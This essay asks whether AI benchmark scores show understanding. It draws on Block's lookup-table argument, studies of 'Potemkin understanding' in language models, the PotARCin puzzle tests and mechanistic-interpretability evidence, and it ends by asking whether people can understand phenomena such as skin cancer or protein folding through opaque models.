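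Alison Hills holds that understanding requires intellectual abilities, which she calls "cognitive control". A person might accept a friend's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the needy, with only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand why giving is right, the person must be able to use that connection, for example to draw conclusions about similar cases. Similarly, a pupil who understands why heating a can raises the pressure inside must be able to explain the rise in her own words and work out what cooling the can would do.

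In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation based on a theory that is intelligible to the people who use it. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone skilled in the molecular theory of gases sees at once that squeezing a gas makes its molecules hit the walls more often, which raises the pressure. De Regt also separates understanding from the feeling of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil notes that people often think they know how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong, which is a good reason to separate the two.

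### What scores tell people about a model

An engineer might know only that the earlier chatbot answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a score that about 6 × 10¹³⁹ different sets of mistakes would produce. She does not know what the mistakes depend on, which Grimm requires for understanding. She also lacks the explanation Khalifa requires, because "It succeeds because it is good at mathematics" only restates the score. She can infer that the chatbot will get about 90% of similar questions right, which is a small ability of the kind Hills has in mind, but she could not say what a change to the questions would do. She also has no theory of the chatbot, let alone an intelligible one.

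The engineer would know more if she had a much more detailed record of scores. Suppose testers write each question in two versions, one with an irrelevant sentence added, and the chatbot gets 90% of the plain versions right but only 70% of the others. If the versions differ in no other way, the extra sentence causes the drop. The engineer can now answer one what-if question, and a few hundred comparisons like this would let her answer a few hundred. This is interventional knowledge, although the testers change only the input and not the chatbot's internals.

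It also seems to be a modest kind of understanding. She has part of the map that Grimm asks for, and she knows a correct but shallow explanation of some of the mistakes. She resembles the person chopping onions, although Skow would compare her to the person with the litmus paper.

But the record can never cover every combination of features a question might have. With 20 features that may each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which is too many to test each with enough questions. To predict the results for an untested combination, the engineer has to assume something about how the features' effects combine. If she notices that mistakes become more common as the number of facts in a question grows, she can replace a long list of results with a short rule, the kind of compression that Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect with understanding. Because the rule also covers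 combinations she hasn't tested, she has to check it against new scores.

Even a complete record of a bracket classifier's outputs would not show whether it keeps a running count or deletes "()" pairs, or what would happen if an engineer disabled part of it.

She might guess from the verdicts that the network keeps a tally, and happen to be right. Philosophers disagree about whether a lucky grasp of the truth counts as understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig would say it does if the guess fitted the evidence she had, while Grimm and Khalifa hold that understanding, like knowledge, has to come from a suitable source. The verdicts fit both procedures equally well, so her guess would probably fail Kvanvig's test too.

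### The argument that a high score is enough

People often take a model's high score as a sign that the model itself understands its subject. Their reasoning might go like this:

1. To understand a subject is to be able to handle new cases in it.
2. Broad tests with fresh questions measure that ability.
3. A model with a high enough score on such tests has the ability.
4. Therefore, a model with a high enough score understands the subject.

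Ability-based theories of understanding support premise 1. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before, and it is natural to say her understanding consists in such skills. Grimm and Khalifa, however, hold that her skill with new engines results from her understanding and is only a sign of it.

Freiesleben raises a related problem for the view that a model's abilities are just its behaviour. If "the model understands algebra" means only that it answers algebra questions correctly, its understanding cannot explain why it answers them correctly, because one piece of behaviour does not cause another.

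### The lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block makes the best-known objection to premise 1 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, even if two systems would behave alike in every possible situation, only one of them might be intelligent.

Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. Each time a judge types a remark, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length just by searching a list. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent.

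A defender of premise 1 can fairly reply that the machine never handles a new case, because its programmers anticipated them all. But this casts doubt on premise 2. A judge who sees only the answers cannot tell which ones the machine had stored, so the test does not measure the ability to handle new cases. Another reply is that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its processing. It only passes on what other people decided to say, like a suitor reciting lines that a friend whispers to him.

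The best practical reply is that nobody could build the lookup table. Suppose a judge asks ten questions of 20 words each, and only ten words would make sense at each point. The table would have to cover 10²⁰⁰ possible sets of questions, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the simpler example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so does not contain the answer to 13 × 12. A real machine that passes a long, open-ended test must therefore be doing something other than looking up complete answers.

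Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible, so the reply does not refute his main point that intelligence is not the same thing as intelligent behaviour. But testers deal with machines that people can build, and a good result on a broad test shows that such a machine is not relying on a complete lookup table.

Benchmark performance alone does not rule out extensive memorisation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, and it compares a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who found the answer key online. The paper recommends starting from the hypothesis that a language model is a lookup machine and checking whether the evidence refutes it. It concludes that language models do more than this, because they can blend patterns from their training data into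 new text.

Many possible systems neither look up answers in a table nor understand the task. For example, a bracket classifier that only counts brackets has no stored list of strings, and it gets a perfect score on the familiar test without responding to nesting.

### How high and how broad

Premise 3 has a statistical weakness. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 3 in 1,000 wrong among all questions from the same source. But those mistakes may all be of one kind. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of question that makes up one in 10,000 of the total. The chance that a random test of 1,000 questions includes none of them is

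(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

A model can completely misunderstand part of a subject and still usually get a perfect score if the questions rarely expose the misunderstanding. A perfect score cannot be a requirement for understanding either, because people who understand a subject also make occasional slips. It matters more whether the questions would expose the misunderstandings that a model is likely to have.

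Teachers know roughly how people misunderstand a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why short exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write faulty haiku in a predictable way, so a few good questions are enough to catch the mistake.

They make the idea precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant example or definition x the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

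if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by interpreting the concept correctly. This guarantee covers only F, the set of interpretations people might have, and a language model may have one that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages, for cases where a model answers the keystone correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. In their leading example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly said that they did not rhyme.

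### Measuring Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

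| Task | Overall Potemkin rate | Range across models | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | About 28%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would mean guessing. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that this makes the numbers look worse than they are, and halves all three error rates to undo the doubling. But the researchers describe doubling only the classification rate, so the other two rates were probably 40%, not 20%.

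A second experiment tested whether the models had consistent but mistaken ideas or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and later judged whether its own output was an example of the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, the scores ran from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

In a third experiment, models wrote and answered new questions related to exam questions they had got right, then graded their own answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected the answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because a model may also approve a wrong answer.

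The blog post's most serious criticism is that the study had no human comparison group. Students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry about difficulty only with examples of mistakes that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. The blogger expects that people would do better than the models, which is plausible, but the framework depends on knowing which mistakes people make. A definition may also be a poor keystone. When the researchers also required several correct classifications, success on further questions became only modestly more likely.

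The study's methods also limit what it can show against premise 2. The researchers found the misunderstandings by asking more questions, so their results are good evidence that a narrow test can mislead. But a model that passed all their tasks would have passed a broader test, and the study gives no reason to deny that such a model understands.

### A broader test of newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applies the same approach to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* adds five tasks for each rule: write a program that carries it out, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

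| Model | Ordinary puzzles solved | Puzzles with all five added tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Kimi did much worse than Claude on the ordinary test but about equally well on the broader one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude on the ordinary test and 20.6 points better on the broader one. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

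Some of the drop comes simply from requiring more passes, since a solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this from the effect of breadth, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks and in 20.2% of trials with the same task repeated five times, so varying the tasks reveals failures only somewhat more often.

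Another finding by Beger and colleagues is weaker than it sounds. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time on the original puzzles. They take this as direct evidence of a Potemkin-like failure, but a program that is correct in every case must disagree with a wrong answer, so a low figure is almost guaranteed. A more informative figure would be how often models get the other tasks wrong after writing a correct program.

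The researchers also used low reasoning settings for most of the models and did not measure how many people would pass all five tasks. They checked only that at least one colleague could solve each of their new puzzles in its ordinary form.

The gap between stating a definition and using it may be smaller in some newer models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gave models 1,244 questions in which the prompt changed the meaning of a term. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 63.0% of the time. Following a definition given in the prompt is easier than recalling one and writing a poem to fit it, so these results do not overturn the earlier ones, but they are a reason not to assume that the earlier results apply to every model.

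Other behavioural evidence is mixed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Such a model might name a celebrity's parent but be unable to name the celebrity when given the parent. They also report that models trained only on text organise colour words in a way that matches human colour perception. They conclude that language models have a real but uneven understanding.

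### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem makes an especially good test question because there is no known answer for a system to repeat from its training data. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice.

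Results like this are strong evidence against the lookup hypothesis, but weaker evidence of understanding. AlphaEvolve generates many candidate programs and keeps those that do well on an automatic check, so a long search may account for much of its success. Successes on famous problems also attract more attention than failures, and one solution does not show how a system would handle the rest of the subject. Tests of premise 2 therefore need to cover a broad range of new problems.

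Knowing how a system reached its answer makes such results easier to interpret. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a robot that made discoveries about yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored its background knowledge and rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and revised their probabilities. Anyone who credits Adam with some understanding of yeast can cite these steps as well as the discoveries.

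### Scores as defeasible evidence

These arguments suggest that a high score is defeasible evidence of understanding. It supports the conclusion that a system understands, but further evidence can strengthen or remove that support.

Suppose a tester considers it equally likely that a model uses a general procedure or a set of shortcuts. She thinks a high score has a probability of 0.9 if the model uses the procedure and 0.6 if it uses shortcuts. A high score then raises the odds in favour of the procedure from 1:1 to 0.9:0.6, or 3:2, a probability of 60%. Next, she alters the model's activations, and the answers change as they would if the model used the procedure. If this result has a probability of 0.8 with the procedure and 0.1 with the shortcuts, the odds rise to 12:1, a probability of about 92%.

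Now suppose she learns, before doing the second test, that the questions and answers were in the training data. A high score is then equally likely whether or not the model understands, so the odds return to 1:1. The discovery undercuts the score by removing a reason to think the model understands, without giving a reason to think it doesn't.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose what the internal evidence should look like. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds:

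- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. For example, a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them, as happened when the modular-addition network learned to add on a circle.

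A correlation would not be enough, so they point out that researchers also altered the bridge feature. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Like other steering experiments, this is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms handle a particular task, rather than whether language models as a class understand, because one model can combine general mechanisms with memorised text and rules of thumb. That mixture fits the uneven test results, and it means that evidence of a general mechanism for one task does not justify trusting a model's scores on another.

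We can credit people with understanding after a conversation or an exam because we already know a great deal about them, including how they learn and what mistakes they tend to make. Mancoridis and colleagues' framework makes this background knowledge explicit. Researchers have much less of it for language models, so it is fair to ask for internal evidence about them. As researchers learn which mistakes models make, purely behavioural tests should become better evidence.

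### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Scientists may not care whether a model understands skin cancer if they can use it to understand skin cancer themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Greco separates the object of understanding from the vehicle that gives us access to it. A driver can use a fuel gauge to learn how much fuel is left without knowing how the gauge works, as long as it works properly.

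Emily Sullivan defends a similar view of neural networks in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid and residents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. People can learn from this model without knowing how a program implements it, but it explains segregation in a real city only if there is evidence that its residents behave this way.

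Sullivan compares two image classifiers. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and medical research has already established that a lesion's appearance is connected to the disease. The other was supposed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its predictions were better than chance, but it gave much less understanding because there was little independent evidence about why faces and orientation should be connected. The two networks are about equally opaque, which suggests that the difference in understanding comes from how much evidence supports the connection between the images and what each network predicts.

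In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for a weak sense of understanding but reject it for explanatory understanding, which requires a person to grasp why the phenomenon occurs. They argue that if scientists do not know how a network gets from its input to its prediction, they cannot extract such an explanation from it, however good the evidence linking the network to the phenomenon.

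A driver can see from the fuel gauge that the tank is half empty, but not why the fuel is running out so fast. Similarly, if there is a well-supported link between an opaque skin-cancer classifier and the disease, doctors can use the classifier to identify dangerous lesions, and researchers may be able to use it to decide where to look for causes. The explanation of why those lesions are dangerous has to come from elsewhere, in Sullivan's example largely from existing medical research. Räz and Beisbart therefore seem right about explanation, while Sullivan is right that learning how the network works internally would be of little use if nothing connected it to the disease.

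Opacity can also make the link itself uncertain. The test score of the earlier skin classifier did not show that the classifier relied on surgeons' ink marks, so checking the link also required finding out what the classifier responded to. Researchers can do this without looking inside the classifier, by adding ink to photographs or removing it and comparing the results.

Beckmann and Queloz also take from Sullivan the point that how much people can understand with a language model depends partly on how much understanding there is in the model. A model that has learned the real structure of a subject may contain an explanation that people could recover, whereas a table of answers contains none.

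AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, is a useful test of both positions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that the AlphaFold database covers more than 200 million proteins. Laboratory measurements of many proteins provide the link that Sullivan asks for, and a biologist can use a predicted shape to help explain why a drug binds to one protein and not another. But the accuracy of the predictions does not explain how a chain of amino acids folds into its shape.
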